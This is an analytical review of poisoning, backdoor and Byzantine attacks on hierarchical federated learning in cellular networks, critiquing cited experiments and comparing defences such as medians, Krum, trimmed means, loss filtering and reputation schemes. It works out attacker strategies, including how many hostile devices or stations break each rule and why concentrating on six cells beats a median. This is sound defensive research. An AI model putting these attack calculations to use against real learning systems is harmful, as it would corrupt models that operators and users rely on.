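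The devices learned to classify images using heterogeneous data from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. One, five or ten nodes were malicious. In some runs, all the malicious devices were in an area that two regional servers covered.

Untargeted attacks did little damage to the hierarchical models. Random label flipping had a small effect, though slightly larger in the hierarchical models than in the two-level one. When ten devices flipped the signs of their model parameters, the two-level model's performance fell significantly, while the three-level and four-level models did better, even with the attackers in the overlap area. Alqattan and colleagues attribute this to hierarchical merging, which they believe reduces the influence of individual devices.

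Plain averaging alone does not support this explanation. Ten of 100 devices with equal data have a tenth of the total weight whether or not their updates pass through a regional server. But the devices also train more in the deeper versions. The cloud merges 20 times in each version, while the regional servers merge 40 times in the three-level version and 120 times in the four-level one. Devices train before each of these merges, so they train six times as often in the four-level version as in the two-level one. The deeper models were also more accurate without an attack. Their resilience may come from the extra training rather than the extra tiers.

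Backdoors showed the opposite pattern, succeeding most often with four levels, less often with three and least often with two. The amount of training could explain this as well, because hostile devices had 120 opportunities to teach the model the trigger instead of 20. In *Security of Distributed and Federated Deep Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiments, Alqattan (2025) acknowledges that more frequent merging amplifies targeted attacks. A fair test of depth would give all versions the same amount of local training.

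A model trained centrally on all the data was even more vulnerable to the backdoor than the four-level model, so the attack can succeed without a hierarchy. Alqattan and colleagues substantially reduced the backdoor's success with Neural Cleanse, a method that looks for neurons an attack may have affected and removes their influence. The cloud can apply it to the global model before sending it out.

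### Devices that reach two stations

Backdoors also worked better when the hostile devices were in the overlap area. A false update from there enters two regional models. If both servers give the update full weight, the device has up to twice the influence of one that reaches only one server. Alqattan and colleagues do not specify how their servers weight such devices, so the experiment does not show whether the attack benefited from the extra weight or from the second point of entry.

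Dividing a device's weight between its stations, as in the scheme of Liu and colleagues (2026), would remove the first advantage but not the second. In the network of 11 stations with averages below and a median at the top, three attackers who each reach two stations can replace six who each reach one. They can make up for the halved weight by doubling the false change. With medians at both tiers, 153 attackers could replace 306 if each attacker counted at two stations and each station still counted 101 devices.

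Overlap areas are therefore more valuable to attackers than other places in a cell. They also lie at the edges of cells, where anyone can stand with a phone, so an attacker doesn't need access to the operator's sites.

### Ten hostile servers out of twenty

In their 2024 study, Alqattan and colleagues report that the error rate hardly rose even when ten of the 20 regional servers flipped the signs of their merged models. It rose by at most 0.4% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST in the three-level version, and by 3% to 4% on CIFAR-10 in both hierarchies. This result is difficult to reconcile with plain averaging.

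If ten servers send a model $w$ and ten send $-w$, the average is zero. A network whose parameters are all zero gives every class the same score, so with ten classes it would get about 90% of the images wrong. Further training from that point also cannot teach it to tell images apart, because no signal from the image reaches the output. Real regional models differ and may be weighted unequally in the average, so they would not cancel exactly, but the damage should still be severe.

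The thesis contains a possible explanation. Its plot of these results labels the horizontal axis as the percentage of malicious nodes, with values of 0, 1, 5 and 10. For the 100 devices, percentages and numbers are the same. For the 20 servers, however, 10% would be only two. The average would then be

$$\frac{18w - 2w}{20} = 0.8w$$

Shrinking all parameters by the same factor has little effect on the predictions of a network of the kind used here. Apart from the effect of the biases, it multiplies all the class scores by the same positive number, so the highest score stays the highest. Two hostile servers could therefore flip signs without noticeably increasing the error rate.

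This reading has problems too. One percent of 20 servers is 0.2 servers, and the text of both the paper and the thesis gives the number of hostile servers as one, five and ten. Shrinking the average also doesn't explain why ten sign-flipping devices did significant damage in the two-level version, since they too would reduce it to $0.8w$.

A later chapter of the thesis makes half of the 20 servers hostile and calls this a worst case, chosen to make the attack's influence large enough to observe. This is consistent with the earlier attack being smaller, but does not prove it. The later chapter does not settle the question, because it measures how much the servers' models differ, not how accurate the global model is. The README of the researchers' code repository, *HFL-attacks*, explains how to run the experiments but not the result.

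The arithmetic of averaging strongly suggests that a network cannot withstand false models from half of its stations. The test is not reliable evidence to the contrary until someone repeats it with a clear count of hostile servers.

### How another tier can hide an attack

The later chapter also tests whether a server could recognise the hostile models, and its results appear in a 2025 article by Alqattan and colleagues. They divide the 20 servers into four regions of five and make ten servers hostile. In the regional attack, every server in two regions is hostile and the other two regions are honest. In the distributed attack, the four regions have five, three, two and zero hostile servers.

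A score compares each pair of models and combines the angle between them, the distance between them, their correlation and a measure of how their values are distributed. A standard algorithm then sorts the servers into two groups. The silhouette score, which measures the quality of this grouping, is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart and close to 0 when they overlap.

| Version | Regional attack | Distributed attack | No attack |
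|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels | 0.77 to 0.93 | 0.73 to 0.94 | 0.36 to 0.55 |
| Four levels | 0.72 to 0.93 | 0.56 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.60 |

With three levels, the hostile and honest servers form clearly separate groups in both attacks. With four levels, the distributed attack produces scores close to those without any attack, and the algorithm groups some hostile servers from mixed regions with honest ones. This is probably because the extra tier merges the models within a region and sends the result back, so honest and hostile servers in a mixed region continue from the same model.

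Another difficulty in the four-level version is that the top server receives only four models. In the regional attack, two come from entirely hostile regions and two are clean. In the distributed attack, one contains only false contributions, two mix false and honest ones, and one is clean. Spreading the same ten attackers over more regions therefore leaves the server fewer clean models to compare with.

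A server also cannot treat similarity between models as a sign of safety. On average, the models differed less under attack than in honest training, because the hostile ones resembled each other. Honest models differed strongly because each device had images from only a few classes. With random label flipping in the three-level version, the models in hostile regions were more alike than those in honest regions, so a server that favors the most similar group could choose a hostile one.

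These tests make detection easier in some respects, because the attackers do not adapt and half of the servers are hostile, so the two groups are equally large. A single hostile server that imitates its neighbours would be much harder to separate from the rest.

### How many devices an attacker can realistically control

All these calculations depend on how many devices an attacker can control. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue that research often assumes far too many. Attacks commonly need 20% to 50% of the clients to be hostile, and many studies let the attackers take part in every round. Chen and colleagues consider 1% to 10% more realistic because breaking into many devices is expensive, but this range does not come from a count of hostile devices in real systems.

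A realistic share of attackers, 1% to 10%, means 11 to 111 devices in the network of 1,111. If the cells are equally large, even 111 attackers cannot break medians at both tiers, because they can control only two stations. But six attackers are enough when stations average and the top server takes a median. With a median at the stations and an average at the top, 51 attackers are enough if they form a majority in one cell, though they make up less than 5% of the network.

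Most available software does not use a median at any tier. Chen and colleagues list 14 platforms for running or simulating federated learning, and only three offer robust rules such as Krum. Many deployments would fall in the table row where a single attacker is enough, unless the operator adds a limit on updates.

To measure how much unrealistic assumptions matter, Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks on images, text and tables. They simulated 100 clients under a single server that used FedAvg without a defence and drew ten clients per round. In the idealised setting, clients had similar data and equally good hardware and connections. In the practical setting, the data differed, slower clients trained less, and some updates failed to arrive. Attackers in the practical setting also could not scale up their updates or access those of honest clients. The researchers averaged the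 success rate over the last tenth of the rounds, rather than using only the last round, so a brief success counted for less.

Several attacks worked almost perfectly on many datasets in the idealised setting. Under practical conditions, results varied much more between attacks and datasets. On Texas100 (hospital records), the EdgeCase attack remained consistently effective, while three others had much lower success rates. On Purchase100 (shopping records), the DBA attack reached a high success rate at one share of hostile clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, which an operator would notice. More hostile clients did not always make an attack more successful.

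Several backdoors still worked well on CIFAR-10 and on two text datasets, so practical conditions weaken many attacks without removing the threat. The published results cover only backdoors, although the software also includes untargeted attacks. They provide little evidence about hierarchical systems, because all clients report to one server and attackers cannot be concentrated in one cell.

Chen and colleagues advise against assuming that attackers scale up their updates, because scaling visibly harms the model's ordinary accuracy. This concern applies to the six-device attack, in which each device has to multiply its change by about a hundred. The attack could succeed in a network that has no checks, but it would be easy to notice in one that monitors update sizes or accuracy.

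### When random selection protects and when it does not

Chen and colleagues base much of their case on random selection. They consider a server that draws ten of 100 clients per round and an attack that needs at least four hostile clients among the ten. An attacker would have to control at least 71 clients to have a 99% chance of reaching four in each round. This figure treats the ten draws as independent. If the server cannot draw the same client twice, the minimum is 69, which hardly changes the conclusion.

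An attacker who can wait needs far fewer hostile clients. With ten hostile clients out of 100, a draw includes four or more of them about once every 120 rounds, and at least one in 67% of rounds. Chen and colleagues also correctly calculate that a particular client has a 0.001% chance of being drawn five times in a row. But the chance that five consecutive rounds each include at least one of the ten hostile clients is 13%. Random selection therefore mainly protects against attacks that need many hostile clients in one round or the same client in every round.

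The extra tier protects less when attackers are concentrated at one station. Suppose each station randomly draws ten of its 100 devices per round and takes the median of their updates. If 50 attackers are spread evenly over ten stations, each station has five, and they almost never make up half of the devices drawn. If all 50 are at one station, they make up at least half of the devices drawn there in 63% of rounds.

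Selection can even help the attacker. If 30 of a station's 100 devices are hostile, a median over all 100 never breaks down. If the station draws only ten devices at random each round, at least five are hostile in about 14% of rounds, and the median breaks down in those rounds. Smaller draws make it more likely that a hostile minority of devices supplies at least half of the updates.

Alqattan and colleagues also attribute the weak effect of random label flipping in their study to random selection, because a server that draws few devices rarely draws hostile ones. But they state that the selected clients stay the same throughout training. If so, a hostile device in the selected group takes part in every round, and selection gives no protection after the initial choice.

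The upper tier usually doesn't select stations at random, because there is little reason to leave any out of a network of ten. In Fang and colleagues' simulation, the macro station merges all ten models in every round. If a server instead draws ten clients at random from 100, ten of them hostile, the hostile share of the merge is 10% on average but zero in a third of the rounds. One hostile station out of ten, whether it sends a false model or trains on poisoned data, has its full share of the weight in every round.

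## Screening data and updates at the base station

A base station can examine individual samples or device updates, while the top server receives only the resulting model. A station that trains on raw samples can compare each one with the current model's prediction, and a station that merges device updates can usually test each update before adding it to the average.

The exception is over-the-air merging, where the station receives only the sum of the devices' signals. *Over-the-Air Federated Learning* (2025) contrasts it with conventional schemes, which are slower and use more bandwidth but deliver each update separately.

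The station can also identify from the radio link which subscription sent a message and how many samples came with it. When devices do the training instead, the server has no effective way to check the size or quality of their datasets because the data are private, as *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) points out.

### Filtering samples by their loss

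When attackers are spread across all cells, every station's model is somewhat wrong, so the macro station cannot rely on a majority of clean models. Fang and colleagues therefore remove suspect samples before training, using a method they call local loss pre-filtering. The method works because an accurate model makes much larger errors on false channel data than on authentic data.

The station runs the current global model on every sample in its cache and computes the loss $\ell$, the squared difference between the model's estimate and the label. It then converts each loss into a score between 0 and 1:

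$$\Phi(\ell) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{k_\sigma\,\mu}{\sqrt{2}}\,(\ell-\mu)\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the median loss in the cache, and erf is the error function, used to calculate areas under a bell curve. The curve is meant to be a truncated Gaussian, a bell curve cut off at zero because a loss cannot be negative. Fang and colleagues compared this curve with the losses of 300 simulated samples and set $k_\sigma$ to 0.6. A sample with the median loss scores 0.5, and one with a far larger loss scores close to 1.

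A sample that scores above 0.95 is suspect. The station replaces it with a copy of a randomly chosen trusted sample, so the cache stays the same size.

The inequality in the printed algorithm's filtering rule appears to be reversed. The algorithm puts samples that score above the threshold into the trusted set and the rest into the untrusted set, so a station that followed it literally would keep only the samples that fit worst, even though the filter is meant to remove anomalies.

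The formula also seems to contain an error. It multiplies $\ell-\mu$ by $k_\sigma\mu$, which makes the cut-off depend on the units of the loss. If $k_\sigma\mu$ is meant to be the standard deviation, the formula should divide by it. With that correction, a sample is suspect if its loss is more than about twice the median, which is sensible. In the earlier one-parameter example, with a parameter of 0.6 and 20% of the labels reversed, authentic samples have a loss of 0.16 and reversed ones 2.56. The cut-off is about 0.32, so the filter flags every reversed sample.

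Fang and colleagues tested the filter with 20% of the phones hostile, spread across all ten cells. The attacks used outdated, identical or reversed channel data. The macro station merged the models with StoMedian, their own median-based rule. They compared the results with two baselines that left out 20% of the authentic data instead of adding false data. With the filter, the error settled within about ±1 of baseline 2's in all three attack modes (they give no unit). It did not fall as low as baseline 1's, which they attribute to unavoidable detection errors. This would make sense if baseline 2 used the filter and baseline 1 did not.

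The paper describes the improvement in convergence as slight but concludes that the filter effectively mitigates widespread attacks. The test favours the filter in one respect, because the same simulator supplied the authentic data for the initial training, the stations' caches and the evaluation.

The filter works much less well against an attack on a single station. In the earlier example with 300 hostile phones around one station, 81% of the cache was false, so the median loss would be that of a false sample. With reversed labels and a parameter of 0.6, the cut-off would rise to about 5.1 and every sample would pass the filter. Even if the filter found all 600 false samples, it would replace them with copies of the 140 authentic ones, so the station would keep its inflated weight under FedAvg unless the macro station counted only the samples that passed the filter.

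### Unfamiliar data and a faulty starting model

A large loss means that the sample does not match what the model has learned. The label may be false, or the model may never have been trained on such a channel. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that when the data vary widely, the filter may remove new features that the model should learn.

If a new building changes the channel for a tenth of the phones in a cell, their samples have large losses, so the station replaces them with copies of familiar ones. The model does not learn the new channel, and the station replaces such samples again in the next round. A change that affects the whole cell, such as heavy rain, may cause less trouble because it also raises the median loss. The filter is therefore most likely to discard useful data when a change affects only a minority of phones, which produces the same pattern of losses as a minority of attackers.

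The filter also needs a model that is already fairly accurate, which the initial training is meant to provide. Once poisoned data have corrupted the model too far, authentic samples have the larger losses, as in the earlier example, and the filter tends to discard them. An attacker might cause this gradually, starting with labels that are only slightly wrong. Whenever some of these pass the filter, the model becomes a little worse at screening data in the next round.

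### Keeping a record of each device

Fang and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no decision with a gradual one that takes each phone's past behaviour into account. A phone with a long record of accurate reports could then send an unusual sample without the station rejecting it immediately.

*A Reliable and Resilient Framework for Multi-UAV Mutual Localization* (Fang, Han and Schotten, 2023) describes a scheme for drones that work out their positions from reports by other drones. Each drone gives the others a reputation between 0 and 1, which determines how much their reports count. A report that fits the expected measurement error receives a reward of 0.3, and one that doesn't fit receives a penalty of 0.7. Older behaviour gradually loses influence, so a drone can recover its reputation once it stops sending false reports.

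In simulation, this worked well against coordinated false positions. With 30% to 40% of the drones hostile, it cut the average error from 10.8 to 2.05 metres, compared with about 1.6 metres without an attack. It made little difference against coordinated jamming, which also increased the scheme's expected error for the affected drones.

The drones can also share their reputations, giving more weight to the opinions of drones they trust. Stations could do the same for phones that move between cells. But the drone study did not examine in depth attacks in which some hostile drones send false positions and others vouch for them. A hostile base station could cause similar problems by giving honest phones bad reputations.

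None of this involved federated learning. A closer test comes from Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2025), in *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation*, where a single server merges updates from ten clients that learn to recognise attacks in network traffic. It finds the geometric median of the updates and measures each update's distance $\Delta$ from it. An update has full weight up to a distance of 3, none from 7 upwards, and a proportional weight $\phi(\Delta)$ in between. The server also keeps a reputation $r$ for each client:

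$$r_{\text{new}} = \rho\, r_{\text{old}} + (1-\rho)\,\phi(\Delta)$$

The number $\rho$ sets how much the past counts, and the client's final weight is proportional to $r\,\phi(\Delta)$. Accuracy was 98.7% on traffic from a private 5G test network with 70% of clients hostile. It fell to 84.8% when the server used only the current distance, and to 78.5% when it used only the reputation, because attackers did considerable damage before their reputations fell.

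The 70% figure needs some caution because the method can survive a hostile majority only if the attackers' updates differ enough from one another. If seven out of ten clients all sent the same false model, they would control the geometric median, and the server would then penalize the honest clients. The method is also sensitive to its thresholds. Raising the upper one from 7 to 20 reduced accuracy to 72.6%. Sheikhi and colleagues attribute this drop to excessive penalties for honest clients, but by their own formula a higher threshold makes the screening less strict, so the drop more likely came from admitting more false updates.

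Histories can also help when the station receives only the sum of its clients' updates. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), the server checks whether the model became clearly worse after a round and, if so, lowers the reputation of every client that took part. Clients with a low reputation are less likely to take part again, but they regain it through successful rounds. Because the server can't tell which client was responsible, honest clients that share a round with an attacker also lose reputation for a while.

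### Testing updates on trusted data

A station that merges device models can test each one on data it trusts. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), the server computes the loss of every client's model on trusted data. A standard clustering algorithm splits the models into a low-loss group and a high-loss group, and the server averages only the low-loss group. The method does not require knowing how many clients are hostile.

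The simulation ran for 50 rounds with ten clients, five of which became malicious in round 15. The table gives the average accuracy on MNIST after that round.

| Rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Flipped signs | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on trusted data | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| Plain average | 98.4% | 36.7% | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| Median | 98.4% | 41.3% | 10.0% | 12.6% |
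| Multi-Krum | 98.5% | 49.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

Multi-Krum did as well as the trusted-data check against false models but failed against flipped labels, because the five poisoned models were more alike than the honest ones. On CIFAR-10, however, it matched the trusted-data check in all three attacks. Multi-Krum had the advantage of being given the number of attackers.

Kritharakis and colleagues sketch why the check works for the simplest case, in which the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss. Suppose the loss on the trusted data never differs from the true loss $f$ by more than $\delta$. The chosen model does at least as well on the trusted data as any honest model, so

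$$f(x_{\text{new}}) \le \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} f(x_i) + 2\delta$$

where $H$ is the set of honest clients and $x_i$ is the model that client $i$ sends. The number of attackers does not matter as long as one client is honest. Everything depends on $\delta$, which is small only if the trusted data are plentiful and representative.

The simulation met both conditions, since the server had about 4,000 trusted MNIST images and all clients had similar data. With heterogeneous data, an honest model from an unusual area could be placed in the high-loss group. A backdoor could also pass the screening, because trusted data without the trigger do not reveal it.

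*FLTrust* (2020), which checks only the direction of updates, needs less data. In tests on MNIST, 100 trusted samples were enough, as long as they did not differ too much from the clients' data.

Base stations could make this condition easier to meet, since devices in one cell may have similar data even if cells differ. In *FoggyTrust*, Rassou and Gonzalez (2026) run the FLTrust check at ten intermediate servers, each with ten clients and its own trusted set, and average the results at the top. In their main simulations, where 20% of clients were hostile, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack designed to defeat the trimmed mean rose from 32.6% with a single FLTrust server to 51.7%, close to the 54.0% without an attack.

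The improvement did not hold for poisoned data. With flipped labels on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 50.0%, compared with 52.8% for the single server. Rassou and Gonzalez suggest that real gradients from false labels look plausible and that a server with ten clients has less room for error than one with 100. The test also made each group unusually uniform by grouping clients by their most common class. On wildlife photographs grouped by region, where light and weather varied within each group, plain averaging did best, even under attack.

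Local checks also need more trusted data in total. When Rassou and Gonzalez divided 100 trusted samples among the ten servers instead of giving each server 100, MNIST accuracy without an attack fell from 96.3% to 78.8%.

### When the reference may be poisoned

When a base station trains alongside its devices, the dataset it could use to check their updates usually consists of samples that devices uploaded. In semi-federated learning, a hostile device can therefore send a false gradient and also poison the data that the station would use to check it. In hybrid learning, weak devices upload data and capable devices send updates, so an attacker would need to control both kinds of device to do both.

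In the straight-line example, suppose the true slope is 1, the current model has a slope of 0.8, and a fifth of the station's labels have their signs reversed. A model trained on the station's data would have a slope of 0.6, so the reference update points downwards. A check on direction would then reject all the honest devices, which propose an increase towards 1, and accept attackers who propose a decrease. With many parameters, the reference update would rarely oppose the honest updates so completely, but it would still favour the attackers.

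Checking the loss tolerates errors in the reference better in this example. If the inputs have a mean square of 1, an honest model with a slope of 1 has a loss of 0.8 on the poisoned reference, while a fully reversed model has a higher loss of 3.2. However, an attacker who sends a slope of 0.6 gets a loss of 0.64, which is lower than both. The attacker can therefore pull the model towards the error already in the reference, but not much further.

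Unrepresentative reference data can also make screening fail. In *AGRAMPLIFIER* (2023), FLTrust failed on CIFAR-10 when the bias of the reference set reached 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a check based on error rates remained effective. The bias came from uneven sampling rather than an attacker's choice of samples, so a deliberately poisoned reference set could be worse.

The safest solution is to use reference data that the suspected devices did not supply. In *Federated Art Chase*, the provider keeps 1,000 of the clean images it used for initial training and runs FLTrust with them. An operator could do the same with the 200 samples that Fang and colleagues use for initial training, or take measurements with its own equipment. But old measurements become less useful as the channels change, and a station that relied on them could reject honest updates that reflect new conditions, so the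 operator would have to keep collecting trusted data for each area.

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a way to test updates without collecting samples. The server records how the global model changes over the first rounds, generates a synthetic dataset from that record, and uses the dataset to test later updates. The server builds the dataset only once, so attackers active from the beginning could influence it.

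In semi-federated learning, the blending and noise that disguise uploaded samples also make false ones harder to recognise. A blended honest sample may have a large loss simply because it does not look like real data.

### Limiting an attacker's share

Quotas, authentication and range checks limit how many samples an attacker can supply and how extreme each one can be, without requiring the station to work out which samples are false.

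A quota per device helps when a few phones send a lot of data. Suppose 70 honest phones send two samples each and ten hostile phones send 60 each. The false samples make up 81% of the cache. With a quota of two samples per phone, their share falls to 12.5%, the same as the attackers' share of the phones. A quota does not help if each attacker sends only a few samples, as in the attack with 300 phones, so its value depends on how well the network can tell real phones from invented ones.

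Authentication makes it harder to add identities, because the attacker needs another valid subscription or has to take over another phone for each one. It does not stop a genuine phone from reporting false measurements. A range check limits extreme labels but can let reversed ones through.

The macro station can limit each station's weight in the same way. In the attack with 300 phones, counting no more than 200 samples per station would reduce the targeted station's weight from 37% to 14% and false data's share of the merged training from 30% to 11%. The targeted station's own model would still be trained mostly on false data, and honest stations with more data would lose some influence.

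*Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting* (Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler, 2020) tested a cap of this kind in ordinary federated learning. One client claimed to have 10 million samples, which gave it more than 99% of the weight in an MNIST test where all 100 clients together had 60,000. Accuracy fell quickly even with a median or trimmed mean, because these rules also used the reported counts as weights.

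Portnoy and colleagues capped clients' claimed sample counts at the highest value that kept the largest 10% of clients to no more than half of the total weight. Together with a robust rule, this cap preserved accuracy even when 10% of clients were hostile and each claimed a million samples. Without an attack, it did about as well as using the true counts, whereas ignoring the counts reduced accuracy. The setting would be too generous for a network of ten stations, because a surrounded station with 37% of the weight is already below the 50% limit.

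There is less evidence for the other limits. The case for per-device quotas and range checks in channel estimation is based on calculations like those above. In *New Key issue on the robustness of the RAN AI/ML framework* (2022), Ericsson asked 3GPP to treat data poisoning as a key issue in its study of AI in radio networks. Later drafts propose authentication but do not measure how much it reduces the share of false samples in a station's cache.

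## Combining base-station models when some may be false

A macro station that has neither the base stations' samples nor trusted data of its own can only compare the models it receives with each other. Robust merging rules therefore work only if most of the models are sound and the sound ones resemble each other.

### Trimmed mean, median and Krum

The trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median treat each parameter separately. For the trimmed mean, the server sorts the $N$ values it has received for a parameter, drops the $a$ lowest and the $a$ highest, and averages the rest:

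$$w_g = \frac{1}{N-2a}\sum_{n=a+1}^{N-a} w_{[n]}$$

Here $w_{[n]}$ is the $n$-th smallest value. Fang and colleagues describe a version that weights the remaining values by sample count. The median drops everything except the middle value, or the middle two if $N$ is even.

Krum compares whole models. Its inventors, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, first considered choosing the model with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. That withstands one attacker but not two. One attacker can send an extreme model that shifts the centre of the whole group, and the other can send a model that lies exactly at the shifted centre. Krum therefore counts only near neighbours. If the operator assumes that $f$ models are false, the score of model $n$ is

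$$s(n) = \sum_{m \,\in\, \text{nearest } N-f-2} \lVert w_n - w_m \rVert^2$$

and the model with the lowest score becomes the global model.

Suppose seven stations each report a single parameter. Five honest stations send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6, which average 1.1, and two attackers both send 5. The operator expects two false models, so the trimmed mean drops two values at each end and Krum uses three neighbours. The value 1.0 has the lowest Krum score, because its nearest neighbours are 0.9, 0.8 and 1.2 and its score is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09, while each 5 scores 26.

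| Rule | What the operator must set | Result in the example | False models tolerated out of ten | Out of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Nothing | 2.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | How many values to drop at each end | 1.27 | Up to 4, if it drops at least as many | 1 |
| Median | Nothing | 1.2 | 4 | 1 |
| Krum | The assumed number of false models | 1.0 | 3 | 0 |

Krum tolerates fewer false models because its guarantee requires $N > 2f + 2$. If three of the seven stations send 5 and the operator sets $f$ to 3, Krum compares each model with only its two nearest neighbours. Each false model's nearest neighbours are the other two, which are identical to it, so all three score zero and Krum selects one of them.

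Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure how well such rules can work. They divide the squared distance between the merged model and the average of the honest models by the honest models' average squared distance from that average. The rule's robustness coefficient is the largest value this ratio can reach. It is infinite for every rule unless false models are in the minority, and even then no rule can bring it below $f/(N-2f)$, where $f$ of the $N$ models are false.

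If one of ten stations is false, this limit is 0.125. The paper's formulas give a coefficient between 0.8 and 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum if it averages the nine models with the lowest scores. The paper contains the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, although practitioners already preferred it to Krum.

### Sample counts as weights

The median in the table gives every station equal weight. Portnoy and colleagues found that weighting stations by sample count makes the median vulnerable to false counts. Even accurate counts can remove its protection against false models.

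Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight merging rules on medical data from groups of four and six hospitals or regions. These group sizes are closer to the number of base stations than the dozens of clients usually simulated. In a set of skin images from six centres, one centre held 53.4% of the training data, so a median weighted by sample count always returned that centre's model, even when every centre was honest. When that centre attacked, accuracy fell to about 12%, close to guessing.

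One trimmed mean first dropped values based on the number of centres, not their weight, and then weighted the rest. It lost 3 percentage points to the attack itself, while the weighted median lost 25. Fang and colleagues' trimmed mean also drops values before weighting the rest.

A surrounded base station could also reach half the total weight. In the earlier example of 1,000 phones that send two samples each, this would take about 445 hostile phones around one station. A weighted median would then return that station's model, while the unweighted median would still ignore it.

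### How StoMedian works

For each parameter, the median uses only one or two of the ten values. StoMedian, proposed by Fang and colleagues, instead uses all ten and gives less weight to those far from the median. It treats each parameter separately, in four steps.

1. The server puts each value $w$ on a logarithmic scale. A positive value becomes $-\log(w+\epsilon)$ and any other value becomes $\log|w-\epsilon|$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that avoids the logarithm of zero.
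2. It takes the median $\mu$ of the scaled values as the centre.
3. It computes their standard deviation $\sigma$ as the spread.
4. It gives station $n$ a weight from a bell curve around the centre, multiplied by the station's sample count $l_n$, and averages the original values with these weights:

$$p_n \propto l_n \, \exp\!\left(-\frac{(w_n^{\circ}-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) \qquad\qquad w_g = \sum_n p_n w_n$$

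Here $w_n^{\circ}$ is the scaled value, and the weights $p_n$ add up to 1.

Fang and colleagues adapted StoMedian's "stochastic filter", a bell curve, from FedBE. FedBE fits a bell curve around the FedAvg model, draws several models at random from that curve and combines their predictions. StoMedian's printed algorithm uses only the height of the curve and draws nothing at random.

StoMedian uses a logarithmic scale because most neural network parameters are close to zero, where false and honest values can differ by very little. Suppose nine stations with equal caches send 0.1 and a tenth, with the same cache, sends −0.1. On the logarithmic scale, these values become 2.3 and −2.3. Their standard deviation is 1.4, so the tenth station lies more than three standard deviations from the centre and gets 0.4% of an honest station's weight. StoMedian returns almost exactly 0.1, while FedAvg returns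 0.08.

However, the scale places honest values of 0.001 and −0.001 far apart, at 6.9 and −6.9, although they are practically the same. It also places 1 and −1 at about zero, so the filter can't distinguish them. The rule therefore depends on parameters staying small without scattering around zero.

More seriously, StoMedian does not limit how far a single malicious station can move a parameter. An extreme value increases the spread, so a lone outlier among ten equal stations never gets less than about 0.4% of an honest station's weight. If the tenth station sends 1,000 instead of −0.1, the merged value is about 0.5, while the median stays at 0.1. The station could also restore its weight by overstating its sample count, so StoMedian would need the limits on update size and sample counts described earlier.

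### StoMedian against FedAvg, FedMedian and FedBE

Fang and colleagues compared the four rules over 20 rounds in their simulated network of ten stations. They measured the model's error on authentic channel data not used to train it. In the runs with an attack, 20% of the phones sent reversed channel data.

| Rule | No attack | Attackers around one station | Attackers spread across the stations |
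|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Slower at first, then about level with FedBE and StoMedian | No protection | Failed |
| FedMedian | Slowest to improve | Resilient | Failed |
| FedBE | Slightly better than StoMedian | Little protection | Failed |
| StoMedian | Clearly better than FedAvg at first | Resilient, similar to FedMedian | Failed |

FedBE's weakness probably comes from centring its curve on the average, which the attack has already shifted. StoMedian improves on FedMedian by learning faster when there is no attack. A station one standard deviation from the centre still gets 61% of the highest weight, so the filter discards little when all stations are honest.

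For FedMedian, the result also holds for malicious local models, which the simulation did not include, because when nine of ten models are sound, the median lies within their range whatever the tenth contains. For StoMedian, it holds only if the false values are not extreme.

The attack was also simple, and the stations had similar data. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that about 40% used simple attacks, such as flipped labels or signs, and about half used similarly distributed data.

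A defence can look much better than it is if it is tested on an easy dataset, with client data that varies little, or against a weak attack. In tests of the trimmed mean with 20% hostile clients and FedAvg-style training, an attack designed for this rule reduced accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on MNIST but by up to 50 on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under the same attack fell from 80% to 59% as the clients' data became more varied, because false updates are easier to hide among widely scattered honest ones. A stronger attack reduced it to 51%.

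StoMedian's ranking may therefore not hold in a network whose cells differ greatly from one another, or against the evasive attacks described earlier. Comparing StoMedian with other defences is also difficult because, as Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, studies in this field use different datasets, ways of dividing the data, attacks and measures.

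### Why these rules fail when every station is poisoned

All four rules failed against the spread attack because it leaves no majority of clean base-station models. For example, in the one-parameter model from earlier, the correct value is 1, each of the 1,000 phones sends two samples, and 200 phones send reversed labels.

If all 200 phones are near one station, its cache contains 160 authentic and 400 false samples, so it learns −0.43, while the other nine stations learn 1. If the phones are spread evenly, a fifth of the samples in every cache are false and all ten stations learn 0.6.

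| Where the 200 hostile phones are | What the stations learn | FedAvg | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around one station | Nine learn 1.0, one learns −0.43 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| Divided among six stations | Four learn 1.0, six learn 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Divided among all ten | All learn 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

FedAvg gives the same result each time, as in the earlier examples of plain averaging. The median removes the whole error when the attack targets one station, but none of it when the attack reaches all ten. The trimmed mean, Krum and StoMedian would also return 0.60 in the last row, because every model has that value and comparing them cannot reveal a shared error.

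The median does worst in the middle row, where the attacker concentrates on six stations, just over half, and makes it less accurate than the plain average. An attacker who knows the macro station uses a median would therefore do better to target six cells than to cover the whole network.

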